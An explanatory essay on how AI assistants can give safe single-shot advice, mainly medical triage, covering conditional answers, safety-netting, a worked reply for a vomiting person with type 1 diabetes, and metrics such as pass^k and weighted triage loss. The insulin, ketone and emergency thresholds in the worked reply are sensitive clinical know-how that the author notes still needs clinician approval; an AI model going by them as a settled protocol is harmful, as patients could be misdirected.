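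The existing rules allow the assistant to answer without asking first. The advice on asking is a "guideline", the weakest level of instruction in the document, and context can override it. A user can supply that context by writing that a neighbour needs the phone back in a minute. A charity whose text line gives each caller one reply could instruct the model not to ask. The model can't account for the limit if neither the user nor the charity mentions it.

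OpenAI has since replaced this edition. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (OpenAI, 29 October 2026) announces a version organised around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that a new subsection explains how models should use conversations, memories and other context to work out what people want. This could reduce the need for questions, but mostly for people who have used the assistant before. A first-time user on a borrowed phone has no stored memories, and the phone owner's memories could mislead the assistant.

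Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the two editions similar in philosophy and practice. By his account, a model facing an ambiguous question should cover all the likely meanings if possible, and seek clarification as needed or offer a safer alternative. Covering the likely meanings suits someone who can't reply, if the answer is short enough that they can find the part that applies.

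Models don't always follow published rules. Guo and Wolfe (2026, *Introducing Model Spec Evals*) tested OpenAI's models in March 2026 with 596 prompts covering 225 specific rules in the Model Spec. An AI grader scored each reply from 1 to 7, and only a 6 or 7 counted as compliant. Overall compliance ranged from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, with the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking at 87%.

These figures are weak evidence of whether the models ask at the right moment. The test has fewer than three prompts per rule on average, so it measures compliance with any one rule only roughly. Guo and Wolfe also warn that they didn't weight the scores by importance or by how often each situation arises in real use. A model could also comply perfectly and still leave the person who needed a Valentine's card without one.

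Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, relies less on specific rules. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. Because stopping to wait for a person can waste a lot of time on long autonomous tasks, Anthropic suggests that Claude find a way to ask someone a question, or make choices that are clear and reversible, and keep working in the meantime. This is like giving a provisional answer with a question, although a user with only one message may not be able to reverse what they do next.

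The constitution has a firmer rule for emergencies. When someone's life is at risk, Claude should direct users to emergency services or give basic safety information, whatever the business deploying it has instructed. If the person with diabetes wrote that they couldn't keep fluids down, a reply that only asked for a meter reading would fall short of this rule, no matter how likely the person was to answer.

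## Can one answer carry its own follow-up?

An assistant usually asks a question because different answers would lead to different advice. If there are only a few possible answers, it can give the advice for each one instead. A user who can't write again can then follow the advice that applies, as long as they can find out for themselves which answer is true.

### Turning a question into a condition

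Suppose the assistant would otherwise ask the person with type 1 diabetes whether their blood sugar is high. To turn that question into a condition, the assistant has to work out which answers would change the advice, what the person should do in each case, and what they should do if they can't find out. The result is advice such as "if it is above this level, or you can't check, go now".

This person needs the words "or you can't check", and guidance for patients doesn't always put them next to the warning signs. *High blood glucose (hyperglycaemia) in type 1 diabetes*, from NICE, England's health guidance body, tells people with high blood glucose that they might have ketoacidosis if they are also vomiting or out of breath, but someone without a meter can't tell whether that applies to them. A sick-day chart from the CYP National Diabetes Network (2026), a UK network for children and young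 people, sends patients to hospital if they can't keep fluids down, have ketones above 3 mmol/L and can't keep their glucose in target. Read literally, that rule requires two measurements. The NHS's *Diabetic ketoacidosis* page has a separate line telling people who have symptoms of ketoacidosis but don't know their ketone level to call 999 or go to A&E, the emergency department.

Writing out the condition can also reveal that the follow-up question was the wrong one. Ketones can build up without high blood sugar in someone who isn't eating, and the CYP National Diabetes Network tells patients who are unwell to check ketones whatever their glucose level. The advice "If your glucose is normal, stay at home" would therefore be dangerous for some people. An assistant that asked only about glucose might make the same mistake one turn later, where it would be harder to spot.

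Some conditions still depend on a reply, even though they look like a plan:

| Question | The user can act alone | The user has to report back |
|---|---|---|
| Can you keep fluids down? | If small sips of water come back up, go to A&E | If you're still being sick in an hour, tell me |
| When is your court deadline? | If the letter says this week, or you can't find a date, ring the court today | Send me the date and I'll explain what to file |
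| What medicines do you take? | Show a pharmacist all your medicines before you take this one | List them and I'll check for interactions |

The question about medicines has too many possible answers for the assistant to cover, so the best it can do is send the user to someone who can look at the list. Six yes-or-no questions have 64 possible sets of answers, but if any one alarming answer is enough reason to go to hospital, six short conditions with the same instruction will cover them all. An insulin dose, however, depends on the combination of the glucose reading, the ketone reading and the person's usual daily total, and a plan that covered every combination would be unusable.

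Sometimes a model neither asks for a missing detail nor says when its advice applies. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) describes GPT-4o's reply to someone who wanted to clear mucus from a child's throat. The reply suggested water, milk, soup or herbal tea, but water, soup and tea can be fatal for an infant. A few words in the reply about the child's age would have made the advice safe without a second message.

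### A full reply to the person with diabetes

Suppose the person lives in the UK and writes that they have type 1 diabetes, have been vomiting since this morning, have no working meter and are using a neighbour's phone. The left column below is a complete reply, in the order they would read it.

| Text of the reply | What it does |
|---|---|
| Go to A&E now. Vomiting with type 1 diabetes can mean ketoacidosis, which is an emergency, and without a test you can't rule it out. | Gives the default action and the reason |
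| Don't drive. If nobody can take you straight away, call 999 before you give the phone back. | Says what to do if the first option fails |
| Call 999 now if you are confused, very sleepy or breathing unusually deeply. | Gives checkable conditions for faster help |
| If you are shaky or sweaty, your sugar may be low. Have a sugary drink and still go. | Covers the opposite problem |
| Keep taking your background insulin, even if you can't eat. Don't guess at extra doses. | Prevents two dangerous mistakes |
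| Tell them: I have type 1 diabetes. I've been vomiting since this morning and can't check my glucose or ketones. | Gives the person a summary to read aloud |
| You can wait only if you have stopped vomiting, are keeping drinks down and have no other symptoms, such as thirst, stomach pain or tiredness. Even then, test your ketones within two hours. If you can't, or if you vomit again, go to A&E. | Sets the exception, the time limit and what to do if the person can't check |
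| If the result is over 3 in blood or over 2+ in urine, go to A&E. If it is lower but above normal, call 111. | Explains what to do with a test result |

The NHS page supports the default action, the ketone levels and the advice not to drive. It also tells people not to stop insulin when they aren't eating. T1D Exchange, a US diabetes organisation, advises anyone who can't keep fluids down to call their healthcare team and go to the nearest emergency department. According to Close Concerns, the American Diabetes Association's current standards also list being unable to drink as a reason to seek medical attention. The NHS page was due for review in June 2026, so a developer should check for a newer version.

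Other parts of the reply rest on judgment. The two-hour limit comes from the interval UK guidance recommends between repeat tests, and nobody set it for a person without a meter. The NHS also counts being sick as a symptom of ketoacidosis, so a strict reader of its page might send this person to A&E even if the vomiting had stopped. A clinician would need to approve the exception before anyone used it with patients. The line about low sugar comes from ordinary first aid rather than the ketoacidosis guidance.

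Insulin is the hardest part to get right. The NHS says not to skip doses, and Healthify's *Diabetic ketoacidosis (high blood ketones)*, a New Zealand guide, says to keep taking background insulin whatever the ketone level. But a stomach illness can also make blood sugar fall. For people with insulin pumps, *A Nutritional Approach to Optimizing Pump Therapy in Type 1 Diabetes Mellitus* recommends a cautious reduction of 20–50% in such cases and warns against stopping completely. Without a reading, the assistant can't tell whether to raise or lower the dose, so the reply doesn't suggest one. The user has another reason to go in for care, since nobody can safely choose the dose at home.

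*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* instructed chatbots to provide a summary to read aloud whenever they sent someone to get care. The summary would help a frightened person at a reception desk, and the clinician would learn from it at once that nobody has measured anything. But the same instruction had the chatbots ask questions before giving advice, so a person who sent only one message would never have received the summary.

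### Safety-netting when there is nobody to return to

Doctors have long given patients conditional plans, a practice they call safety-netting. *Optimising GPs' communication of advice to facilitate patients' self-care and prompt follow-up* (Friedemann Smith, Lunn and colleagues, 2022) starts from the GP Roger Neighbour's 1987 description of the practice as three questions for the doctor: what should happen next if the diagnosis is correct, what would reveal a mistake, and how to respond to one. When the user has only one exchange, the assistant won't be there to notice that it was wrong, so the user must be able to answer the last two questions from the reply.

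In 2009, GPs and hospital doctors in Oxford agreed that this advice, for acutely ill children, should say that the diagnosis is uncertain, exactly what signs to look for, exactly how and where to get more help, and how long the illness is likely to last. They added that a worried parent shouldn't wait for that time to pass before seeking help.

Doctors don't always meet this standard. *Safety-netting advice documentation in out-of-hours primary care* examined 1,886 consultation records from 2013 to 2020 and found some safety-netting advice in 78% of them. Only one in five included how long to wait before seeking help if symptoms persisted. Doctors may have given more advice than they recorded.

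When a chatbot tells a user what to do if they get worse, it has to name a service that the user can reach without the chatbot. It can't simply copy what GPs tell their patients. *Safety-netting communication during telephone consultations* found that GPs usually kept responsibility for the patient and didn't usually direct them to services outside the surgery. "Call us back if it gets worse" works for a surgery that will answer the phone, but it is useless to someone who used a chatbot on a borrowed phone and can't get back to it.

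There is little evidence that safety-netting prevents harm. *Can safety-netting improve cancer detection in patients with vague symptoms?* reports a search that found no trials or systematic reviews. Researchers may also be reluctant to run the most informative trial, which would withhold safety-netting from a control group. *Development of a tool for coding safety-netting behaviours in primary care* notes that this may be unethical because safety-netting is now routine.

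The best trial evidence concerns children. Burvenich, Bos and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of safety-netting approaches for acutely ill children*, reviewed 30 studies from high-income countries. Compared with usual care, safety-netting advice on paper reduced the odds of an antibiotic prescription by about a third and of a return visit by about a quarter. The certainty of the evidence ranged from moderate to very low. The drop in return visits is also hard to interpret, because some parents may have stayed at home when they should have come back. None of the review's five main outcomes shows whether seriously ill children got help in time.

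Doctors sometimes give parents a conditional plan in the form of a delayed prescription, to use only if the child doesn't get better. In one study of 284 participants in the review, the odds that a child took antibiotics were about a hundredth as high with a delayed prescription as with an immediate one, when both groups also got written advice. In another study, children with a delayed prescription were more likely to take antibiotics than those with no prescription. So parents often waited, but some later gave the antibiotics. Neither result shows whether the children who took antibiotics were the ones who needed them.

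Current chatbots include safety-netting in most answers that need it. Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026) put 150 patient questions about breathing and lung problems to three chatbots in July 2026 for *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*. They never answered a chatbot's questions, so the physicians graded only what a user with one interaction would have received. Complete safety-netting had to include which changes should prompt the user to seek help, how urgently to seek it, and limits on self-care.

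| Chatbot | Complete safety-netting | Under-triage of high-risk questions | Median length | Median reading level (US school grade) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | 88% | 8% | 182 words | 10.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79% | 16% | 156 words | 9.6 |
| Grok 4.1 | 70% | 22% | 139 words | 9.1 |

The safety-netting figures cover the 100 questions for which the answer key required safety-netting. The physicians graded it separately from the level of care, so a chatbot couldn't make up for a dangerous main recommendation by adding a good list of warning signs.

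These results probably overstate how well the chatbots advise people who leave out important facts. Xiao and colleagues removed 12 candidate questions because they contained too little clinical information, and a conditional plan matters most for questions like these. No patient read the answers, so nobody knows whether a complete safety net would lead patients to the right action.

### Single sessions that psychologists design to be complete

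Some psychologists plan for a single contact from the start. *Bridging the gap* describes single-session interventions as structured sessions that assume the person will come only once, though they may return. One practical reason for this design is low retention. The same article reports that the median therapeutic app keeps only 4% of its users after 15 days, so most users would leave before finishing a programme that needs six sessions.

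Researchers test these sessions by following people for weeks afterwards. *A Compassion-Focused Online Single-Session Intervention to Reduce Academic Stress in University Students* cites work by Schleider and colleagues in which one online session reduced depressive symptoms and hopelessness in adolescents for up to three months. *Community-based models of care for adolescent and adult depression, suicidal behavior, anxiety* found ten studies that measured the effect of a single session in African programmes, and eight of them reported a significant reduction in mental health symptoms or substance use.

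More sessions may still be better. *Computer-Based Interventions for Problematic Alcohol Use* describes a 2011 analysis in which people did better than the control group by 0.27 standard deviations after a single session and by 0.61 after a longer internet programme. If the results follow a bell curve, an average person would do better than about 61% of the control group after a single session and about 73% after a longer programme. But a 2014 analysis found no link between the number of sessions and the effect. *Dove Confident Me Indonesia* reports that single sessions are less effective on average at preventing eating disorders and poor body image.

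Most of these sessions are quite unlike a chatbot's reply. *Leveraging the Single-Session Intervention approach to address psychological distress* reports that clinicians and other trained professionals delivered most of the sessions in the reviews it covers. The closest comparison is with sessions that people complete alone. *Self‐administered single‐session interventions for mental health in young people* (Ball, Meiser‐Stedman and colleagues, 2026) found 25 randomised trials of such sessions, with 5,628 participants. But the designers of these sessions chose the problem in advance and could test and revise the session, while a chatbot has to write a new reply to a problem it may have misunderstood.

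The field therefore shows that one contact can have lasting effects, but not that a chatbot's reply will. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, talking through a personal problem with GPT-4o brought no lasting gain in well-being. Evaluators can more safely borrow the field's method of contacting people again after a few weeks and comparing them with a control group.

### When people don't understand the plan

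Patients leaving an emergency department are in a similar position to someone who gets only one answer, because they go home with instructions and have to decide for themselves when to come back. Many don't fully understand those instructions. *Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* reports that up to 78% of patients had an incomplete understanding when researchers asked them in the days after discharge, and that patients have more trouble with instructions for care at home than with any other part of the visit. *Utilization of Educational Videos to Improve Communication and Discharge Instructions* reports that about 45–50% of patients understand standard instructions.

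The 78% figure is the worst from several studies, and an incomplete understanding isn't always dangerous. A patient may forget the name of their illness but know exactly when to return. But these patients could usually question a doctor or nurse before leaving.

Difficult wording is part of the problem. Russell, Jacobson and Pavlic (2024), in *Improving Patient Understanding of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, note that hospitals often write instructions at a tenth-grade level or higher, at least four grades above the recommended sixth-grade level. ChatGPT-5.5's answers in the lung study were about as hard to read, with a median reading level of 10.4, even though the prompt asked for clear and concise language.

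Poor understanding can make waiting at home the worse plan, as in the example of the feverish child. The order of the actions also matters. Suppose 100 people send the message about diabetes and vomiting, 60 of them need hospital care, and half of each group miss or misunderstand the conditions. If the reply says "stay at home, but go to A&E if you can't keep fluids down", 30 people who need hospital care stay at home. If it says "go to A&E, unless the vomiting has stopped and you're keeping drinks down", 20 people make an unnecessary trip. When a missed emergency is much worse than an unnecessary trip, the default should be the action that is safe for someone who reads only the first line.

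People can also understand a condition and still misjudge whether they meet it. *Ketosis Home Management in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes in Germany* found that people's confidence in preventing ketoacidosis at home didn't match how they handled a test case. So "if small sips of water come back up" is a better condition than "if you feel you can manage". Friedemann Smith and colleagues found that patients better understood what to look for when a clinician demonstrated a check, such as pressing a glass against a rash to see whether it fades. A chatbot can't demonstrate a check in plain text, but it can describe one that needs no medical judgment.

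A condition must also separate dangerous cases from harmless ones. When someone asked how to tell if they had heartburn, GPT-4o listed signs to check for. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, the reviewer objected that this gave false reassurance, because a heart attack can feel the same. Someone having a heart attack could check the signs correctly, conclude that they had heartburn, and die at home.

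Listing more warning signs catches more emergencies, but it also sends more people with harmless illnesses to hospital. Suppose each sign appears in 5% of harmless cases, independently of the others. About 14% of people with a harmless illness will have at least one sign from a list of three, and about 34% will have at least one from a list of eight. Some of those with no signs will lose sleep checking for them. The assistant should therefore leave out a sign that rarely changes what anyone should do, even if it is medically correct.

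Longer answers have a similar drawback. The diabetes reply is about 180 words long, close to ChatGPT-5.5's median in the lung study. About 40% of it covers the exception for people who may not need to go to hospital. Leaving out the exception would make the reply easier to follow but would send some people with a mild stomach bug to A&E. Putting it at the end is a compromise that lets the people who most need help stop reading before they reach it. *A cross-sectional evaluation of large language model chatbot interfaces* similarly suggests putting a short explanation and the main safety actions first and the details afterwards.

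Friedemann Smith and colleagues recommend that doctors order spoken advice by priority, divide it into small pieces and give patients something to reread. This advice is sensible, but it rests mostly on interviews and other qualitative work, and only two of the 64 research articles in their review were randomised trials. A caller on a voice line has nothing to reread, so for them the diabetes reply should probably be cut to its first instruction and the fallback: go to A&E now, don't drive, and call 999 if nobody can take you.

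## Which metrics suit a single high-stakes exchange?

The same grades can make an assistant look safe or dangerous, depending on how an evaluator combines them. Many common metrics measure whether a model can solve a problem at all, or how well it does on average. Someone with only one exchange needs to know how likely the answer they get is to be wrong, how much harm it could do, and whether they could use it.

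### The chance that one answer fails

Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so two people who send the same message can get different advice. If testers sample n answers to a case and c of them are right, they can estimate the per-draw failure rate, or the chance that one answer fails, as:

per-draw failure rate = 1 − c/n

Suppose three of five sampled answers are right. A user who asks once has a 60% chance of good advice and a 40% chance of bad advice. Other common metrics give very different impressions of the same five answers:

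| Metric | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Majority answer | Right | Whether the most common answer is right |
| pass@5 | 1 | The chance that at least one of five answers is right |
| pass^5 | 0 | The chance that all five answers are right |
| Per-draw success | 0.6 | The chance that one user's answer is right |

The general formulas, with C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a, are:

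pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

With three right answers out of five, pass@2 is 0.9 and pass^2 is 0.3. Both equal the per-draw success rate when k is 1.

Programmers use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, because they can run a model's code against tests and keep an attempt that works. A person asking about chest pain sees only one answer and has no such test for it. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark for customer service agents, introduced pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, to measure consistency. Pass^k suits a company that will handle the same request many times and wants to get it right every time, but it understates the chance that a single customer gets the right result.

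Rankings can change a lot between these metrics. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), a test of financial auditing, ran each model eight times per task:

| Model | One run | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.69 | 0.44 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.18 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.28 | 0.18 |

Gemini 3.8 Flash scored lowest of the 11 models on a single run but tied for third on pass^8. Someone who can ask only once would be far better off with Grok 4.6. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 give that person the same chance of a correct answer, although GLM-5.2 is much more consistent. That consistency could still help a developer, who might identify the tasks GLM-5.2 always gets right and use it only for those.

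Claude Opus 5.5 passed at least one of eight runs on 87% of tasks (pass@8) and all eight on 44% (pass^8). It failed all eight on 13% and had mixed results on the other 43%. If every task had been equally hard for it, its average success rate of 0.69 would have given a pass^8 of about 0.05 (0.69^8). *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) shows that when something shared between runs affects success, pass^k is never lower than the average success rate raised to the power k, and is usually higher. Evaluators should therefore report failure rates for each case as well as the average, because an average failure rate of 31% could mean a moderate risk for everyone or certain failure for some people.

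In AcuityBench, Linzmayer and colleagues scored only the most common of five answers, choosing the more urgent level in a tie, so the triage accuracy rates don't measure how often a single answer is correct. If two answers to an emergency say to go to hospital now, two say to see a doctor within 48 hours and one says to see a doctor within weeks, the model gets full marks, though three in five users would have been told to wait. The scoring can also understate accuracy, since a model that is right twice in five draws may get no credit. The researchers could calculate single-answer accuracy from the five samples they already have.

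Five samples per case are still too few to rule out serious problems. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that when every run succeeds, the usual estimate of uncertainty is zero, even though the true failure rate may not be. Five successes out of five are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 45%. Repeated runs of one message also can't show how the model responds when people describe the same problem differently.

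### Weighing a missed emergency against a needless trip

A failure rate treats a needless trip to hospital and a missed heart attack as equally bad. A simple correction is to give them different weights:

loss = over-triage rate + w × under-triage rate

The weight w states how many needless trips are as bad as one case of under-triage. The choice of w can decide which model wins. With AcuityBench's letter format, Claude Opus 4.7 over-triaged 7.7% of cases and under-triaged 7.1%, while the figures for Gemini 2.5 Pro were 18.2% and 2.5%. The two losses are equal when w is about 2.3:

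| w | Letters: Claude Opus 4.7 | Letters: Gemini 2.5 Pro | Written replies: Claude Opus 4.7 | Written replies: Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| 2.3 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.43 | 2.59 | 1.72 |

In written replies, which are what users see, Gemini 2.5 Pro is ahead whenever w is above about 0.5. Hardly anyone would set w below 1, since that would treat a missed emergency as less serious than a wasted trip. For any w of 1 or more, the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash has the lowest loss in written replies of all 12 models.

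These crossover points depend on the share of test cases that are emergencies. Suppose assistant A sends 10% of non-emergencies to hospital and misses 10% of emergencies, while assistant B sends 30% and misses 2%. If half the cases are emergencies, B is better when w is above 2.5. If only one in 20 is an emergency, B is better when w is above 47.5. About half of AcuityBench's clear cases are emergencies, so before comparing losses, an evaluator should reweight the results to match the people who will use the assistant.

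A single w also treats all under-triage alike. Gemini 2.5 Pro under-triaged about 13 cases in the letter format, but at most two of these were emergencies (fewer than 1% of all emergencies). The rest involved less urgent problems, such as a patient who needed to see a doctor within 48 hours but was told to see one within weeks. Telling a stroke patient to stay at home is a far worse mistake. A table with a separate penalty for each combination of correct and recommended care would distinguish these errors, though it requires many more judgments.

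Metrics should also penalize over-triage realistically, because a developer that looked only at missed emergencies could reduce them by sending everyone to hospital. *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs* (Xi, 2026) reports that, across 200 cases, language models' recommended tests and referrals cost 3.2 times as much as physicians'.

### Who should choose the weight?

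The people who would suffer both kinds of harm should have the most say in setting w. Clinicians can estimate how much harm a day's delay does, but they don't know what an ambulance bill or a night away from the children means to a particular family. The health system also has a legitimate interest, because needless visits make other patients wait. A developer has a weaker claim, since it may face blame for missed emergencies without paying for any of the trips.

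*Evaluating clinical utility of multi-category outcome risk prediction models* notes that patients and clinicians can reasonably disagree about the level of risk that justifies treatment. Evaluators could therefore publish the loss for a range of weights, so that a rural clinic and a city hospital can each use their own. They should fix the range before they see the results, because otherwise a company could pick whichever weight makes its own model score best.

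The weight w should also reflect the recovery rate, unless the calculation already includes it. If other people normally correct four out of five under-triage errors in time, w should be five times as high for a user whose errors nobody will correct.

Medical statisticians use a closely related measure called net benefit. Vickers and colleagues developed it in 2006 as part of decision curve analysis, according to *Optimizing Clinical Decision Making with Decision Curve Analysis*. It starts from a threshold, t, which is the probability of disease at which treating and not treating seem equally good:

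net benefit = true positives/n − false positives/n × t/(1 − t)

Here n is the number of patients. For triage, a true positive is an emergency that the assistant sends to hospital, and a false positive is a needless trip. The threshold t and the weight w are two ways to state the same judgment, because t = 1/(w + 1). *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* gives an example in which a missed cancer is four times as bad as an unnecessary procedure, so operating is justified only if the risk of cancer is above 20%.

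If the only options are hospital and home, net benefit equals the share of cases that are emergencies minus loss/w, so both measures rank assistants in the same order for a given w and set of cases. The threshold can be easier to think about than w. A w of 2.3 means going to hospital only if the chance of an emergency is above 30%, which most people would find reckless. A w of 500 puts the threshold at about 0.2%.

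Net benefit also makes it easy to compare an assistant with simple rules. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers* compares each classifier with treating everyone and treating no one, and counts it as useful only if it does better than both. Suppose 5% of users have an emergency, and an assistant catches 90% of those emergencies but also sends 10% of the other users to hospital. The assistant is better than sending nobody if the weight w is above about 2.1, and better than sending everybody if w is below 171.

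### Omissions and the harm of getting no advice

Triage scores cover only advice on where and when to seek care. An answer can send someone to the right place and still cause harm by telling them to stop taking a medicine they need, or by failing to tell them to stop one they should no longer take. NOHARM, a 2026 medical benchmark, measures this kind of harm. In *No-Harm-Jury*, Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa (2026) describe NOHARM as the physician-annotated counterpart to their own automated test.

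The NOHARM team started with 100 questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford Health Care, ten from each of ten specialties. They rewrote the cases to protect patients' privacy. Specialists then chose ten changes per case that should not affect the right advice, such as an irrelevant past illness, which produced 1,000 variants. To build the answer key, the team had eight language models suggest good and bad actions for each case, then condensed these into 4,249 options. Three physicians rated every option, for 12,747 annotations.

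The physicians rated each action from 1 to 9. Leaving out an action rated 7 or above counts as an error of omission, and recommending one rated 3 or below counts as an error of commission. An error is more serious the further the action's rating is from the middle, and it counts as severe only if the physicians unanimously rated the action 9 or 1.

Across 20 language models and four specialised clinical tools, following the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. A grader who checks only whether each statement is true would miss nearly all of these omissions.

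Recommending nothing carried potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than for any of the models. An empty answer can't contain a harmful recommendation, so each of those cases had at least one action that was dangerous to leave out.

The team calculated an overall score by combining precision (how much of the advice was appropriate) with recall (how much of the appropriate advice the model gave), weighting mild, moderate and severe items 1:8:24. It chose these weights because they kept the ranking of models stable. That is a sensible statistical reason, but nobody asked patients whether a severe harm is 24 times as bad as a mild one, so the ratio is a poor substitute for w for someone choosing an assistant for emergencies.

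The figures cover only doctors' questions. The cases were mostly puzzling but not urgent, they included a physician's account of the patient, and the team added details where information was missing. Many of the correct actions, such as ordering a blood test, are things only a clinician can do. We therefore can't use the error rates to estimate how often the same models would give a parent or a diabetic patient dangerous advice.

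NOHARM's method carries over better to advice for the public. A panel could list what a person might do after sending a message, such as calling an ambulance, taking another tablet or driving to hospital, and rate the harm of doing and of not doing each one. Omissions would probably still matter a great deal. Many of those in NOHARM concerned counselling and follow-up, which a user with only one exchange needs in the first answer. The automated grader was strict and often counted an action as missing if the answer only implied it. That may be unfair when the reader is a specialist's colleague, but a frightened layperson may well not infer the action.

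The team also ran a randomised study in which 101 physicians each wrote plans for six cases, two with ordinary resources, two with GPT-5.4, and two with anything they liked. AI assistance improved their plans. When they used the AI, they averaged only 1.8 exchanges, and those who sent more messages did no better. They often left out the model's good recommendations, as members of the public did in the Oxford trial. If they had included every recommendation, their plans would have scored higher than both the ones they wrote and the AI's alone.

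Another NOHARM experiment suggests that models could reduce harm by reviewing or combining each other's answers before a single-shot user sees them, provided that a strong model does the final review. Teams of models from different companies did better than models that reviewed their own work, presumably because their members made different mistakes.

### Better than what?

The 37% is a fair baseline for a specialist who sends back an empty reply, but a poor one for a member of the public. People who get no advice still make decisions, and some would have gone to hospital anyway.

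Suppose 100 people with dangerous symptoms consult an assistant, and 60 of them would have gone to hospital without it. The assistant tells 80 to go and 20 to stay at home, and its advice is unrelated to what each person would otherwise have done. If everyone follows the advice, 32 people go who would have stayed, and 12 stay who would have gone. The net gain is 20, but the assistant has endangered 12 people who would have been safe without it. An evaluator should report those 12 as well as the net gain, because a developer may be responsible for them in a way that it isn't for people it failed to help.

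The right baseline depends on what the person could realistically have done instead. For someone with a neighbour's phone and a minute to use it, the baseline might be their own judgment. For someone at home with an internet connection, it is probably a search engine or a health service website, as in the Oxford trial's control group. A health service deciding whether to replace a nurse phone line with a chatbot should compare the chatbot with the nurses.

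A user with no other help may still judge a familiar illness quite well and an unfamiliar one poorly, so evaluators should not assume the worst baseline. Testers can measure the user's own judgment by asking people what they would do before showing them the assistant's answer, as Kopka and colleagues did. This takes little effort and would show whether the assistant changed a good decision into a bad one.

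### Harm scores from a jury of models

Having three physicians rate thousands of options is expensive, so Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa used language models instead. A small model, Ministral-14B, answered 3,000 medical questions, and five models scored each answer from 0 to 1 on seven kinds of harm, including false information, loss of autonomy, financial cost and loss of privacy. The researchers flagged an answer as critical if its median score for any kind of harm reached 0.4.

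The jury flagged 13.4% of answers to MedQA exam questions, 9.0% of answers to questions from another exam collection and 2.9% of answers to questions about research abstracts. In all three sets, most flags were for false or incomplete information.

These rates illustrate the method, but nobody knows how many of the flagged answers were dangerous, because no physician labelled them. The cut-off is also questionable. The jurors' instructions described scores from 0.2 to 0.5 as "Acceptable (minor concerns)", so a score of 0.4 could get an answer classed as critical even though the jurors thought it acceptable. Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa acknowledge this and suggest that one of their own examples may be a false positive.

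The jurors' scores differed widely. Gemma 3 gave about twice the average score for social harm, while a coding version of Qwen gave 0.4 times the average for false information. Ministral-14B, which judged its own answers, was the most lenient overall. Taking the median limits the influence of any one biased juror, but it also discards warnings from a minority. If two jurors detect a fatal drug interaction and score the answer 0.9, while three miss it and score the answer 0.1, the median is 0.1 and the answer passes. For high-stakes advice, a human should read any answer that even one reliable juror rates as dangerous.

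Two other choices make the test less suitable for evaluating advice to people who have only one exchange. The standard prompt left out a question about outdated or omitted information, although NOHARM suggests that omissions cause most of the severe harm. The researchers also excluded 151 empty answers, 98 of them to MedQA questions, but a user who gets an empty reply to their only message has received no help. If the 98 empty MedQA answers counted as failures, the MedQA rate would rise from 13.4% to 21.9%.

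### Failures too rare for an average to show

Two assistants can have the same average harm but pose very different risks. Suppose that in 1,000 answers, assistant A does 5 units of harm in each of 100 answers, while assistant B does 100 units in each of 5. Both average 0.5 units per answer.

A tail average, the mean harm in the worst share of answers, can distinguish A from B. In the worst 1% of answers, A averages 5 units of harm and B averages 50. But in the worst 10%, both average 5, so the result depends on how much of the tail the evaluator includes. An evaluator should choose that share in advance and report the ordinary average alongside the tail average, so that readers can judge whether the ordinary average gives the worst outcomes enough weight. Tail averages are also unstable in small tests, because the worst 1% of 100 answers is a single answer.

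Evaluators can also report the score for the group that fares worst. In AcuityBench's letter format, Llama 3.3 70B made almost no errors on cases that needed a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, but Linzmayer and colleagues found that this was largely because it chose that level for most cases. It was wrong on 84.4% of the cases that people could have managed at home. The worst group's score would reveal this pattern, which is hidden when only the score for the 24-to-48-hour cases is reported.

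Evaluators have to choose the groups before they see the results, and each group needs enough cases. If ten groups of 20 cases all have a true failure rate of 10%, there is still about a 36% chance that at least one group will show a failure rate of 25% or more by luck. For single-shot advice, the most useful groups may be ones that ordinary demographic categories miss, such as people with no working meter, no transport or no way to write again.

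A test may also find no failures. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded surgeons that a record without complications doesn't mean there is no risk. They recommended a rule that the statistician Hanley published in 1983, often called the rule of three. If an event hasn't happened in n independent trials, and n is above 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n.

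The rule follows from the chance of seeing no failures in n trials, which is (1 − p)^n when the failure rate is p. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so a clean record makes higher failure rates implausible. A test with no failures in 300 trials is therefore compatible with a failure rate of 1%, or 10,000 failures per million users. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials without a failure.

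Those trials also have to be independent. In NOHARM, results for variants of the same case were correlated at 0.5 to 0.85. With 11 versions of each case, the standard formula for clustered data implies that 1,100 tasks provide only as much information as about 116 to 183 independent ones.

*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the rule is pessimistic and can mislead people who use it to compare options. If one assistant has no failures in 300 trials and another has none in 3,000, their upper limits are 1% and 0.1%. The first may be just as safe and have a higher limit only because its developer tested it less. The limit is best used to decide whether an assistant has been tested enough.

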